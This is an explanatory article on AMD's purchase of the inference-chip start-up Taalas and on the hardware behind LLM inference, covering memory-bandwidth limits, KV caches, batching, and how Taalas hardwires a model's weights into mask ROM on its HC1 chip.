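# AMD's plan to combine Taalas fixed-model chips with Instinct GPUs for AI inference

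## How a chip generates text and why memory limits its speed

In November 2026 the chip maker AMD completed its purchase of Taalas, a Toronto start-up that makes chips for inference, which means running a trained AI model to produce answers. Each Taalas chip can run only one model, because the model is part of the circuit. AMD also makes Instinct graphics processing units (GPUs), general-purpose AI processors that can load any model, and it says it will build systems that combine the two. The reason to combine them is that a GPU's arithmetic units are idle most of the time while it writes an answer for one user, largely because they are waiting for numbers to arrive from memory.

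### From prompt to answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often part of a word. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's Llama 3 family, which has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. In a sample of English text, each token covered 3.94 characters on average. Taalas built the smallest model of the family's 3.1 release, Llama 3.1 8B, into its first chip. The model has about 8 billion weights, numbers set during training that determine what it does. At 16 bits each, they take up 16.06 GB.

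Suppose a user sends this model a prompt of 1,000 tokens. The model turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers, called a vector, and passes the vector through 32 layers. Each layer has two main parts:

- **Attention** brings in the earlier text. From each token's vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys of all the tokens so far, and the better a key matches, the more of that token's value it mixes into the current vector.
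- **The feed-forward layer** handles each token on its own. It multiplies the vector by large matrices that widen it to 14,336 numbers and then narrow it again. For this it needs the weights and the current vector, and nothing from the rest of the conversation.

Based on the published dimensions, the feed-forward part has about 176 million weights per layer, and attention has about 42 million. Because the two parts read different data, a designer can put them on separate chips, as Nvidia does in one of its newer systems.

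After the last layer, the model scores every token in the vocabulary, and the software uses those scores to pick the first token of the answer.

Up to this point the chip has been doing prefill, the phase that processes the whole prompt. All 1,000 tokens go through together, so the chip can fetch a weight once and use it a thousand times. In the next phase, decode, the chip feeds the new token back in, runs it through all 32 layers and gets the next one. Each token depends on the one before, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes through the model.

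Attention uses the keys and values of the whole conversation at every pass. They don't change once computed, so the chip stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. Prefill fills the cache, and each decode step reads all of it and adds one entry.

Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, write that prefill is usually limited by computing power and decode by memory, and that operators often run the two phases on different servers. For the model Qwen3, *FengHuang* (2025) reports that decode reads roughly 100 times as much data per arithmetic operation as prefill.

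### The limit for one user

If a chip has to read a certain number of bytes to produce a token, it can't produce tokens faster than its memory delivers those bytes:

tokens per second for one user ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

To generate each token, the chip reads the model's weights and the user's KV cache from memory. Nvidia lists a memory bandwidth of 4.8 TB/s for its H200 GPU. At that rate, reading the 16 GB of weights in Llama 3.1 8B takes about 3.3 milliseconds, which limits the H200 to about 300 tokens per second for one user, before counting any KV cache. AMD lists 23.3 TB/s for the Instinct MI455X, a GPU launched in July 2026, and the same calculation gives a limit of about 1,450 tokens per second.

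Faster arithmetic would not speed up decoding for one user. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, and a 16-bit weight is two bytes, so the chip does about one operation per byte it reads. The H200 can do roughly 200 operations in the time it takes to read a byte. (This estimate uses half of the 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second on Nvidia's specification sheet, because that figure assumes the chip can skip half of the weights as zeros.) The idle computing units still draw power. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) concludes that, for decode, a chip designer gets more tokens out of a given power budget by putting it into faster memory than into more computing units.

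Quantization stores weights with fewer bits, so the chip has fewer bytes to read. Halving the bits doubles the maximum speed that memory allows, though quantization can lower the quality of the answers. Another method is speculative decoding, where a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass, so one read of the large model's weights can yield more than one token.

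The KV cache adds to the reads, and its size follows from the shape of the model:

bytes per token of context = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value. A head is one of several parallel attention calculations, and the KV heads are the ones with their own keys and values. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, 8 KV heads and a head size of 128, so at 16 bits the cache takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB, per token. The model has 32 attention heads, but they share keys and values in groups of four, which makes the cache a quarter of the size it would otherwise be.

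For a short chat, the cache is small next to the weights. At 8,192 tokens it reaches 1.07 GB, and the H200's ceiling drops from 300 to 280 tokens per second. At 131,072 tokens the cache is about 17 GB, more than the weights, and the ceiling falls to about 144 tokens per second.

Real GPUs often run well below these ceilings. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed Llama 3.1 8B on several Nvidia GPUs using PyTorch, a general-purpose AI framework, without special tuning. With 2,048 tokens of context, an H100 reached only 30% of its limit, while an L4, which has less than a tenth of the H100's bandwidth, reached 78%. Chen attributes the H100's shortfall to the time the host computer needs to launch the many small programs, called kernels, that make up each decode step. To test this, Chen recorded the launches for a similar model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and replayed them as a single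 launch. The H100 became 26% faster and the L4 only 3%, as the explanation predicts. But on the H100 the replay saved only about 3 milliseconds of a roughly 10-millisecond gap, so launch time can't explain the whole gap.

Better software closes some of the gap. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) reports 3.85 milliseconds per token for Llama 3.1 8B on Nvidia's newer B300 with the serving program vLLM, about half the speed the chip's 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth would allow. Manohararajah and Thangarasa work at Exstill, a start-up designing a chip to take over small models from GPUs, so they have a reason to emphasize GPU overheads. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) describes a more radical fix called TileRT, which turns the whole decode loop into a single program that stays on the GPU.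 Running the large model GLM-5 with 8-bit weights on eight B200 GPUs, TileRT generated 494 tokens per second for one user, compared with 136 for the best result from conventional software at the same precision.

So a GPU loses time to memory traffic and to the machinery that lets it run any program. Software can reduce the second loss, but it can't increase the chip's maximum memory bandwidth.

### Many users at once

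Operators rarely run a large GPU for one person. With batching, the chip processes many users' requests in the same step and reads the weights once for all of them. Each user has a separate KV cache, however, and the chip must read every one. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a modelling study from Nvidia's research group, calculates the memory time of a step as the total size of the weights and all the users' KV caches, divided by the bandwidth. Each user receives one token per step, so the throughput, or total tokens per second for all users, is one user's tokens per second times the number of users.

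The table applies this to Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits on one H200, with 8,192 tokens of context per user. The figures are calculated upper limits that exclude all other overhead.

| Users in the batch | Data read per step | Tokens per second per user | Throughput, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.1 GB | 280 | 280 |
| 8 | 24.6 GB | 195 | 1,560 |
| 32 | 50.4 GB | 95 | 3,050 |
| 64 | 84.8 GB | 57 | 3,620 |

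Going from 1 user to 8 raises total output more than fivefold, while each user keeps about 70% of the speed. Going from 32 to 64 adds much less output for the speed each user loses, because KV caches now make up most of the memory traffic and batching doesn't let users share them. Memory capacity also limits the number of users, since about 116 such conversations would fill the H200's 141 GB.

Measurements show the same pattern. Manohararajah and Thangarasa ran the small model Qwen3-1.7B on a B300 with conversations of about 16,000 tokens. As the number of users rose from 1 to 16, throughput rose from 445 to 2,346 tokens per second, but each user's wait for a token tripled, from 2.15 to 6.35 milliseconds. Each extra user added about 0.28 milliseconds to the step, and they calculated that 0.23 milliseconds of this was spent reading that user's KV cache. Energy per token fell by about two thirds,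 which is why operators batch requests. The slowdown can be mild with short contexts. When Chen went from 1 to 4 requests on an H100, with 2,048 tokens of context each, steps took only 25% longer.

Throughput falls steeply at high speeds per user. In one configuration that Shan and colleagues plot, raising the speed per user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cuts the throughput of each GPU from about 5,900 to 200. Throughput largely determines what a token costs to produce, and speed per user determines how long someone waits, so a figure in tokens per second means little unless it is clear which of the two it measures. A chip that gives a single user 3,000 tokens per second has about the same throughput as the H200 with 32 users in the table, but its user gets the answer about 30 times sooner.

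### HBM, SRAM and mask ROM

If bandwidth is the limit, the obvious remedy is faster memory, and the trouble is how little of it fits on a chip.

GPUs keep weights and KV caches in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. HBM holds a lot of data, with 141 GB on the H200 and 432 GB on the MI455X, but all of it has to cross the connection between the stacks and the processor. Ma and Patterson also found that the price of HBM per gigabyte rose 35% between 2023 and 2025.

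SRAM is rewritable memory on the processor chip. Designers can split it into many small blocks, put each next to the arithmetic that uses it and read them all at the same time. Nvidia's LPU, an inference chip that uses technology from the start-up Groq, has 150 TB/s of SRAM bandwidth, about 31 times that of the H200. But it has only 500 MB of SRAM, so the 16-bit weights of Llama 3.1 8B alone would fill 33 LPUs. Cerebras, another chip company, fits 44 GB of SRAM on a processor made from a whole silicon wafer. Ma and Patterson consider SRAM alone insufficient, noting that both Groq and Cerebras later had to add external memory as models outgrew their chips. In a model by Davies and colleagues, SRAM designs are faster for each user, while designs with HBM or similar memory have higher throughput per dollar and per watt.

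Mask ROM is also on the chip, and the factory prints its contents as part of the wiring. Reading a bit takes one transistor, while a standard SRAM cell has six. *ROMA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a design for a ROM-based inference chip, puts the area of a ROM cell at about a third of an SRAM cell's in a 7-nanometre process from the manufacturer TSMC.

| | HBM | SRAM | Mask ROM |
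|---|---|---|---|
| Example | AMD MI455X | Nvidia LPU | TOM, a research design |
| Capacity | 432 GB | 500 MB | about 500 MB, in some 33 mm² |
| Bandwidth | 23.3 TB/s | 150 TB/s | 200 TB/s |
| Rewritable | yes | yes | no |

The ROM column comes from *TOM* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and makes ROM look somewhat denser than it usually is. The design in that paper stores 15 MB per square millimetre because its weights can only be −1, 0 or +1 and it uses no circuitry for the zero bits. *TOM* gives 4.3 MB per square millimetre for ordinary ROM at 7 nanometres. At that density, the 16-bit weights of Llama 3.1 8B would need more than 3,500 mm², while a large processor chip is about 800 mm². Even at 4 bits per weight, they would need around 900 mm². A model of this size therefore fits on one chip only with heavy quantization, denser ROM or a newer manufacturing process.

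Making it fit could make generation much faster. Wang and colleagues estimate that Llama 3 8B, compressed to 2 bits per weight, would generate 24,100 tokens per second for one user when the KV cache is empty and more than 10,000 when it holds 4,000 tokens. These figures come from chip-design software, not from a finished chip.

Weights suit ROM because they don't change between requests. The KV cache grows with every token, so it needs rewritable memory. Both ROM designs put it in SRAM on the same chip, which leaves room for only 1,024 tokens of context in TOM and about 4,000 in ROMA. Even the LPU's entire 500 MB would hold only about 3,800 tokens of context for Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits. The HBM of a single MI455X would hold about three million tokens with the weights already loaded.

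## What AMD bought and what it has said it will build

AMD has not said that it will pair a Taalas ROM chip for the weights with an Instinct GPU for the KV cache. The design looks obvious because it would put each kind of data in the memory that suits it, but AMD's public commitments consist of one sentence, which it issued in August 2026 and repeated in November.

### The deal and its price

AMD (2026) announced on 6 August that it had reached a definitive agreement to buy Taalas, subject to regulatory approvals and the usual closing conditions. The deal closed three months later, although the announcement was headlined "AMD Acquires Taalas". Verdict noted that AMD gave no financial terms at the time of the announcement.

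AMD announced on 17 November that it had completed its acquisition of Taalas. AMD's quarterly report, filed the same month, puts the price at about $2.9 billion in cash and stock, according to Park's (박, 2026) article for the Korean news site iNews24, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*. AMD will pay up to about $1.4 billion of that only under certain conditions. *AMD preuzeo firmu inženjera iz Srbije, Crne Gore i BiH* (2026), in the Serbian magazine NIN, gives the same numbers.

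So AMD may pay as little as about $1.5 billion, just over half of the reported price. Some coverage leaves this out. For example, *Ljubiša i Lejla Bajić te Drago Ignjatović* (2026), in the Bosnian newspaper Oslobođenje, gives the acquisition's cost as $2.9 billion.

Park does not report the conditions for the payment. When a company buys a start-up, such conditions often concern technical milestones, sales or whether key engineers stay. A payment owed only if a particular chip works by a particular date would mean that AMD already has a product schedule it has not published, while one owed to engineers who stay for some years would show only how much AMD wants the team.

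Taalas had raised $219 million in three rounds, according to ServerNews' *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-ускорителей Taalas* (2026), and $169 million of that came in February 2026, about six months before the agreement. The guaranteed part of the price is roughly seven times the $219 million total, and the full price is about thirteen times.

### The company

Ljubiša Bajić, Lejla Bajić and Drago Ignjatović founded Taalas in Toronto in 2023. All three had worked at Tenstorrent, another AI chip company. Ljubiša Bajić, Taalas's chief executive, had founded Tenstorrent and had earlier worked at AMD and Nvidia. Lejla Bajić had been Tenstorrent's vice president for systems engineering and operations and had also worked at AMD. The deal therefore brought some former employees back to AMD, as Nichols (2026) also notes in *US chip giant AMD to acquire Taalas*.

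Taalas had about 25 people and little to sell. Kwon (권, 2026), in *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격*, reports that it had developed a chip for one small Llama 3.1 model and was preparing products for larger models. AMD must have paid mostly for the technology and the people who know how to use it, because one chip for an 8-billion-weight model from 2024 would be hard to value at $1.5 billion.

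According to SiliconANGLE, the Toronto team would join the group run by Vamsi Boppana, AMD's senior vice president for AI, once the deal closed. AMD said the purchase was part of a commitment to keep and add staff in Canada.

Taalas is one of several companies that AMD has bought to fill gaps around its GPUs, and the only one that brought it a new kind of AI chip. AMD (2024) agreed to buy Silo AI, a European AI lab, for about $665 million, and put its team in Boppana's group. AMD (2025) completed the purchase of ZT Systems, which designs server and rack systems; Kwon puts the price at $4.9 billion. In November 2025 AMD added MK1, whose software speeds up inference on Instinct GPUs, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD snaps up MK1 to accelerate inference and reasoning on Instinct GPUs* (2025). In June 2026 it bought Mext, a memory-optimization start-up, and AMD (2026) explained the purchase by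 calling memory "a critical constraint". The most expensive purchase was World Labs, at $8.2 billion. World Labs co-founder Fei-Fei Li becomes AMD's chief scientist, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026).

ZT's designers joined a different part of AMD, the Data Center Solutions unit under Forrest Norrod. If AMD still divides the work that way, the two organizations would probably need to cooperate on a system with both Taalas chips and Instinct GPUs.

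### AMD's two commitments

In the August press release, AMD wrote that it plans to "integrate the technology into its accelerator roadmap" and to develop "system-level solutions" with Instinct GPUs. Almost any claim about AMD's intentions depends on how much AMD committed to in those two phrases.

An accelerator roadmap is the series of AI chips that a company intends to develop. If Taalas's technology is on AMD's roadmap, some future AMD accelerator should use something Taalas invented. The accelerator could be a chip like Taalas's existing one, with a whole model in the circuit, or a GPU with a block of fixed weights in the same package. It could also be a programmable chip that uses Taalas's design methods but has no fixed weights, because AMD promises to use the "technology" and does not mention chips.

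AMD describes that technology just as broadly, writing that Taalas optimizes "inference dataflows", the paths that data takes through the hardware, and so reduces the computing and memory bottlenecks of general-purpose designs. AMD does not mention in the release that the weights are part of the circuit or that each chip can run only one model. The closest it comes is a quotation from Bajić about "building the hardware around the model". The analyst firm Futurum states directly in *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* that Taalas hardwires a trained model's weights into the silicon.

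The omission is weak evidence about AMD's plans, because a press release for investors may leave out technical details for no particular reason. Still, AMD has not publicly committed to selling a chip that runs a single model.

"System-level solutions" could mean a server containing both kinds of chip, separate racks connected by a network, or little more than software that sends each request to the right machine. If the two chips work on the same token in one server, they must exchange data many times while generating it, but they hardly need to communicate if software only chooses which machine answers a request.

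The release also describes how the two plans relate in two different ways. According to the summary at the top, AMD will integrate the technology to deliver systems together with Instinct GPUs, which makes the combined system the purpose of the integration. The main text presents the roadmap and the systems as parallel plans, which leaves room for AMD to sell a Taalas-based accelerator separately. The difference may arise only because AMD shortened a sentence for a bullet point.

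AMD also says the technology will "complement" its Helios racks, Instinct GPUs, EPYC processors and ROCm software. That statement does not commit AMD to putting Taalas chips into Helios racks or making them programmable through ROCm.

AMD writes that the purchase strengthens its "long-term" AI roadmap, which suggests that customers should not expect a product soon. It also mentions "real-time, high-volume applications", which suit a fixed-model chip. Real-time applications benefit from high speed for each user. High volume matters because a chip that runs only one model has to earn back its design cost from requests to that model.

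AMD does not present the deal as a move away from GPUs. At a product launch in July 2026, a few weeks before the agreement, chief executive Lisa Su said that there is no one-size-fits-all solution in chips. Kwon reports that Su still expected GPUs to keep most of the AI chip market because they can support new models flexibly. StorageReview also interprets Boppana's comments on the deal as an argument for a broader range of chips, not for replacing GPUs. One inference from Su's general remarks is that Taalas chips would take over work where the model stays the same for long enough and GPUs would do the rest, but AMD has not said which work it would give to each.

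### From August to November

AMD's November statement on completing the acquisition was no more specific about its plans. According to Park and Oslobođenje, AMD again said it plans to bring the technology into its accelerator roadmap and develop systems with Instinct GPUs. It again placed Taalas alongside EPYC, ROCm and Helios.

In August, Boppana said that AMD lets customers use the right computing solution for every AI workload, and that Taalas strengthens AMD's portfolio by delivering better inference performance and efficiency. In November, he said that inference is developing quickly and that customers need a wide range of solutions suited to their tasks. He said AMD is using Taalas to expand its ability to offer that performance and efficiency.

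The November version sounds slightly more cautious, since expanding an ability is a weaker commitment than delivering a result. But Park published it in Korean and Oslobođenje in Bosnian, so such a small difference could easily come from translation. The repeated commitments are better evidence than the wording, because AMD did not drop either plan or narrow it to a particular product between August and November.

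AMD appears to have said nothing more about Taalas products since then. Oslobođenje's article of 23 November, six days after the deal closed, contains no newer information about what AMD will build.

### What AMD has left open

AMD has yet to answer some basic questions about the plan:

- **What the product is.** AMD has given no product name and has not said whether it will sell a separate chip, a part of a GPU package or a complete system.
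- **When it will arrive.** "Long-term" is the only indication. AMD has been more definite about chips from its partner Cerebras, which it said in July it would integrate into its systems before the end of the year. Nvidia also moved faster after its deal with Groq in December 2025, and presented a chip based on Groq's technology the following March.
- **How AMD will manufacture it.** Because ROM density depends on the manufacturing process, nobody outside AMD can estimate how many chips a larger model would need without knowing which process AMD will use.
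- **Which models it will run.** AMD could choose popular models with published weights and offer chips for them, or customers could order chips for their own models. In the first case AMD takes the risk that demand moves to another model, and in the second the customer does.
- **Who will buy it.** AMD has named no customer. That is a bigger gap here than it would be for a GPU, because an operator can load a different model onto a GPU if the first one falls out of use.
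- **How it will share work with the GPU.** AMD has not said whether the two chips would work on the same answer or handle different requests.

It is also unclear whether AMD will keep Taalas's existing chips and online service. Bajić said in August that joining AMD would give Taalas the scale and resources to accelerate its innovation, which suggests they may continue, but he did not promise that either would.

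AMD's earlier purchases give some reason for doubt. CRN's *AMD Paid $36M On Smaller Acquisitions This Year* reports that after buying ZT Systems, AMD kept the design teams and sold the manufacturing unit to the electronics company Sanmina for $3 billion. When AMD took on engineers from Untether AI, another developer of inference chips, in June 2025, it said it wanted their skills in compilers, low-level software and chip design. In both cases AMD mainly wanted people who could improve its own products. ZT is the more encouraging precedent, because CRN credits its designers with helping AMD build rack-scale systems around Instinct GPUs and win OpenAI as a customer. AMD could likewise use Taalas's engineers and methods in its own systems while Taalas's first chip disappears from the market.

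## How Taalas builds a model into a chip

When AMD agreed to buy Taalas, the start-up had shown one chip, HC1, which it calls a technology demonstrator. HC1 runs only Llama 3.1 8B and has no high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each weight sits in the circuit at the point where the chip multiplies by it, so the chip doesn't have to fetch weights from separate memory.

Taalas has kept the details of its method secret. In February 2026, Ljubiša Bajić and Paresh Kharya, then its vice president of products, outlined the method for The Next Platform's article *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*. The only other public information is a few numbers, but they rule out many possibilities.

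### A token's path through HC1

Kharya described a block of mask ROM for the weights linked to a block of SRAM for data that changes. In an ordinary mask ROM, every cell contains a transistor, and the factory stores a bit by either connecting the transistor to the output wire or leaving the connection out, according to lecture slides from a US engineering school, MSOE's *ROM* (2021). In one common version, the connection is a via, a small vertical piece of metal between two layers of wiring. HC1's ROM probably resembles that version, since Taalas can put a new model on the chip by changing only two metal layers.

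When a token's vector reaches HC1's first layer, the circuits multiply it by fixed attention weights and add up the products to form the query, key and value. The key and value go into the KV cache in SRAM. The chip then compares the query with all the stored keys. Both numbers in each of these multiplications change from one request to the next, so this step needs ordinary multipliers fed from SRAM rather than fixed circuits. The result passes through more fixed weights and into the feed-forward layer, whose weights are all fixed.

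A GPU would now fetch the second layer's weights. In HC1, according to the blog post *How Taalas "prints" LLM onto a chip?* (2026), the first layer's results move along wires into the second layer's own circuits, and so on through all 32 layers. The post is a reconstruction by a programmer outside Taalas who claims only a hobbyist's grasp of language models, but its account follows fairly directly from what Bajić has said. If every weight has its own means of multiplication, then every layer has its own arithmetic circuits and the chip has no weights to reload.

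Taalas stores the weights using 3 bits for some and 6 for others, so they take up between 3 and 6 GB. It reports a speed of about 17,000 tokens per second for one user. To match that, a conventional processor generating one token at a time would have to read the weights at 51 to 102 TB/s, or two to four times the bandwidth of AMD's MI455X.

This arrangement leaves most of the chip idle when it generates text for a single user. Each token is in only one layer at a time, and the next token can't start until the chip has generated the current one, so on average about one layer in 32 is working. Prompts keep more layers busy because their tokens are all known in advance and can follow one another through the layers. Tokens from other users could also fill the idle layers during decode if the SRAM has room for their KV caches.

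### What is fixed and what can change

The weights and the precision at which Taalas stored them are permanent. The number of layers and the width of the vectors presumably are too, since they determine how the circuits connect. Bajić writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the size of the context window, which is the amount of text the model can take into account, remains adjustable and that the model can still be fine-tuned through LoRA adapters.

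An adapter leaves the original weights alone and adds a correction to their result. If a layer multiplies its input *x* by a large fixed matrix *W*, the adapted layer computes

*Wx* + *B*(*Ax*)

Here the matrix *A* reduces the input to a short list of numbers, and *B* expands that list. The length of the list is the adapter's rank. HC1 can compute *Wx* in its fixed circuits, keep *A* and *B* in SRAM, and add the adapter's output to *Wx*.

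At rank 16, a common choice, an adapter for all the large matrices in the layers of Llama 3.1 8B has about 42 million weights, or half a percent of the model's total. At 16 bits each, they take up 84 MB, which would hardly matter on a GPU. On HC1, however, the adapter shares SRAM with the KV cache, and 84 MB could otherwise hold the cache for 640 tokens of context.

An operator could use adapters to give HC1 a company's house style or train it for a narrow task such as sorting support requests, but an adapter wouldn't turn Llama 3.1 8B into a newer or larger model.

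### One transistor per weight

Bajić told The Next Platform that Taalas's ROM can "store four bits away and do the multiply related to it" with a single transistor. He said this was "fully digital" and called it a clever trick that Taalas didn't want to publicize.

In *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a design for building OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 120B into a set of chips. They estimate that a circuit multiplying by one fixed 4-bit number needs 42.5 transistors on average, which is far fewer than a normal multiplier needs.

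HC1 doesn't have enough transistors to give each of its 8 billion weights a 42.5-transistor multiplier. That would take about 340 billion transistors, and the chip has 53 billion. This works out to about 6.6 per weight, including those used for the SRAM, adders, attention circuits and control logic.

The area is just as tight. HC1 measures 815 mm², and TSMC makes it in a 6-nanometre process. At the density that Guan and colleagues give for ordinary ROM at 7 nanometres, 3 GB of weights would fill about 700 mm², leaving little room for multipliers, and 6 GB wouldn't fit. So Taalas must be doing something unusual, although these numbers don't prove Bajić's claim. Ordinary ROM with multipliers shared among many weights might also stay within the transistor count, but it would be hard to fit into the area.

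#### How one transistor could be enough

Outside engineers have suggested that the chip selects products instead of calculating one for each weight. A 4-bit weight can have only 16 values, so an incoming number has only 16 possible products. In Llama 3.1 8B, each number entering a feed-forward layer is multiplied by 14,336 weights in the first matrix alone. The chip could calculate the 16 products once, with 16 multipliers, and carry them on 16 wires past all of those weights. At each weight, one transistor would connect to the wire with the right product, and the position of that connection would encode the weight.

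If this guess is right, it explains why Taalas needs such low precision, since 8-bit weights would require 256 wires. But a product is several bits long, so a single transistor could pass it on only if the bits came one after another. The chip also has to add the products, 4,096 of them for each output of that first matrix. Bajić's claim covers storage and multiplication but not addition, which must use some of the other 5.6 transistors per weight.

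The Next Platform counted 14 patent filings under Bajić's name. Taalas's filings on parameter encoding and mask-programmable ROM cover subjects relevant to such a scheme. But companies often patent several ways of doing the same thing, so even a filing that fully described selection would not prove that HC1 works that way.

Another outside guess is that the transistor works as an analog device, scaling a current in proportion to the weight. Bajić's description, "fully digital," contradicts that, although ROM has used analog-style tricks before. According to *Two bits per transistor* (2018), Intel needed a compact multi-level ROM to fit the internal program of its 8087 arithmetic chip, which went on sale in 1980. A cell that holds two bits this way has to produce four distinguishable signal levels instead of two. Selecting among wires would avoid this, because every wire would carry an ordinary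 0 or 1.

The "four bits" in Bajić's description don't match HC1 exactly. He says that HC1 uses a custom 3-bit base format and that the standard 4-bit format comes with the second generation, HC2. He may have been describing the method in general or the next chip. A 6-bit weight in HC1 might consist of two 3-bit pieces and take two transistors.

#### A published method with similar density

Liu and colleagues have published another digital trick, which is to add the inputs that share a weight before multiplying. Suppose four inputs 1, 2, 4 and 7 have the weights 3, 5, 3 and 5. The usual calculation takes four multiplications: 3×1 + 5×2 + 3×4 + 5×7 = 60. Grouping the inputs by weight takes only two: 3×(1+4) + 5×(2+7) = 60. A neuron in gpt-oss 120B has 2,880 inputs but only 16 possible weight values, so 16 multiplications are enough.

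In this design, each input runs along a metal wire to the region of the chip assigned to its weight's value, so the wire's route stores the weight. The inputs arrive one bit at a time, so adding them up is little more than counting the ones. For a test matrix, the circuit took up slightly less area than the SRAM needed just to store the same weights. A version with a separate fixed multiplier for each weight was about 15 times as large.

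The academics' complete design puts roughly 7.5 billion 4-bit weights on each 827 mm² chip. Taalas's HC1 holds 8 billion on a chip of almost the same size. Its manufacturing process is older, but some of its weights use fewer bits. Taalas's density is believable even if we don't know its method, because the academics came close to it with a published one.

Research on calculating inside ROM has also used much older manufacturing processes. In *Cramming More Weight Data Onto Compute-in-Memory Macros*, Yin, Chen and colleagues report a density of 3,984 kilobits per square millimetre at 65 nanometres. Even at 3 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 8B would need about 6,000 mm² at that density, more than seven times the area of HC1.

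### How much conversation fits on the chip

Taalas has not published the amount of SRAM on HC1, but the transistor count limits it. If each weight takes one transistor, 45 billion transistors are left. At six transistors per bit of SRAM, the chip could hold at most 7.5 billion bits, or 0.94 GB. With a 16-bit KV cache of 128 KiB per token, that would hold about 7,100 tokens.

The real figure must be lower than this upper bound, because the calculation leaves no transistors for adders, attention or anything else. The table shows how the bound falls if the weights need more transistors, and what happens when 32 users, one for each layer, share the chip.

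| Transistors used for weights | Most SRAM possible | Context for one user | Context for each of 32 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, one per weight | 0.94 GB | 7,100 tokens | 220 tokens |
| 16 billion, two per weight | 0.77 GB | 5,900 tokens | 180 tokens |
| 24 billion, one per bit at 3 bits | 0.60 GB | 4,600 tokens | 140 tokens |

Taalas tested HC1's speed with about 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At 16 bits per value, the cache for those 2,000 tokens would need 262 MB of SRAM. That much SRAM takes 12.6 billion transistors, nearly a quarter of the chip's total.

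Storing the cache at 8 bits would double all the context figures in the table, at some risk to quality, but HC1 would still fall far short of the longest conversations that GPUs handle. The 16-bit cache for 131,072 tokens is 18 times the upper bound for HC1's entire SRAM.

Serving many users runs into the same limit because their caches share the SRAM. 220 tokens is perhaps a paragraph or two of text, so the operator has to choose between filling the idle layers with other users' work and giving one user a usable context. HC1 could therefore handle short, independent requests well, such as classifying messages or rewriting sentences, but it would be a poor fit for a coding assistant that has to keep whole files in context.

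### Larger models on several chips

Kharya said the next generation would hold up to 20 billion weights per chip, 2.5 times as many as HC1. Bajić's plan in February 2026 was to build a mid-sized reasoning model first, still on HC1 technology, and then a frontier model on HC2, with deployment in winter. The Next Platform gave a somewhat different schedule, with a 20-billion-weight Llama model by summer and a frontier model running across several cards by the end of the year.

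Bajić promised "considerably higher density" for HC2 but didn't name its manufacturing process. If HC2 had the same 53 billion transistors as HC1 and used one for each weight, 20 billion weights would leave room for at most 0.69 GB of SRAM. A newer process could make room for more.

Even a chip that holds 20 billion weights is far too small for a frontier model. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion weights and would need 34 such chips, close to The Next Platform's guess of around 35. Kharya's estimate of a "few tens" of chips for trillions of weights looks optimistic, since one trillion would need 50.

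Taalas plans to link the chips in a pipeline. Each chip holds some of the model's layers, runs them and passes the resulting vector to the next chip. The weights and KV cache for those layers stay on that chip, so very little data moves between chips. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers is 8 KB. Even at 17,000 tokens per second, that comes to about 140 MB/s, and a fast PCI Express connection, the standard slot for server cards, can carry several hundred times as much.

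Delay is the harder problem. Wccftech's *This new AI chipmaker Taalas hard wires AI models into silicon* reports a Taalas figure of 12,000 tokens per second per user for DeepSeek R1 on 30 chips. At that speed, each token has 83 microseconds to pass through the pipeline, or 2.8 microseconds per chip, including the transfer to the next one. A few slow connections between chips would use up that time, however fast the arithmetic.

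The 12,000 figure is most likely a projection, though Wccftech presents it as something Taalas has already achieved. Each of the 30 chips would need to hold about 22 billion weights, which HC1 can't do, and in the same month Bajić said the frontier model for HC2 had not yet been made.

A longer pipeline also leaves more circuits idle. One user's token occupies one chip at a time, and the other 29 do no work unless they are processing other requests. Adding chips adds SRAM, but keeping them busy takes more users, who also need caches.

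#### Why mixture-of-experts models waste fixed circuits

Most large models now use a mixture-of-experts structure, which makes the idle share even larger. Each feed-forward layer consists of many alternative networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Gpt-oss 120B has 128 experts in each of its 36 layers and uses 4 of them for each token, leaving 97% of the expert weights idle.

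A GPU stores the unused experts in HBM, which costs less than processor area, and its arithmetic units compute only the experts the router picks. A fixed-model chip needs arithmetic circuits for all 128 experts. Because a token is also in only one layer at a time, a single user of gpt-oss 120B would keep about one in 1,150 of the expert circuits busy.

The waste is mainly in silicon, and much less in electricity. In the design by Liu and colleagues, the fixed-weight circuits take up 69% of each chip's area but use only 25% of its power, which they attribute to the small number of active experts. Serving many users activates more experts, but some are used more than others. An operator using GPUs can load extra copies of a busy expert, whereas the number of copies in fixed circuits is set when the chips are made.

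### A hardwired design that keeps HBM

Liu and colleagues worked out a design for a complete fixed-model system that runs a large mixture-of-experts model. They divide gpt-oss 120B among 16 chips in a four-by-four grid. Every layer is spread across all 16 chips, with eight experts per layer on each chip. This lets the chips work on the same layer together, but they have to exchange partial results several times in every layer. In a Taalas-style pipeline, chips would communicate only when a token moves from one chip to the next.

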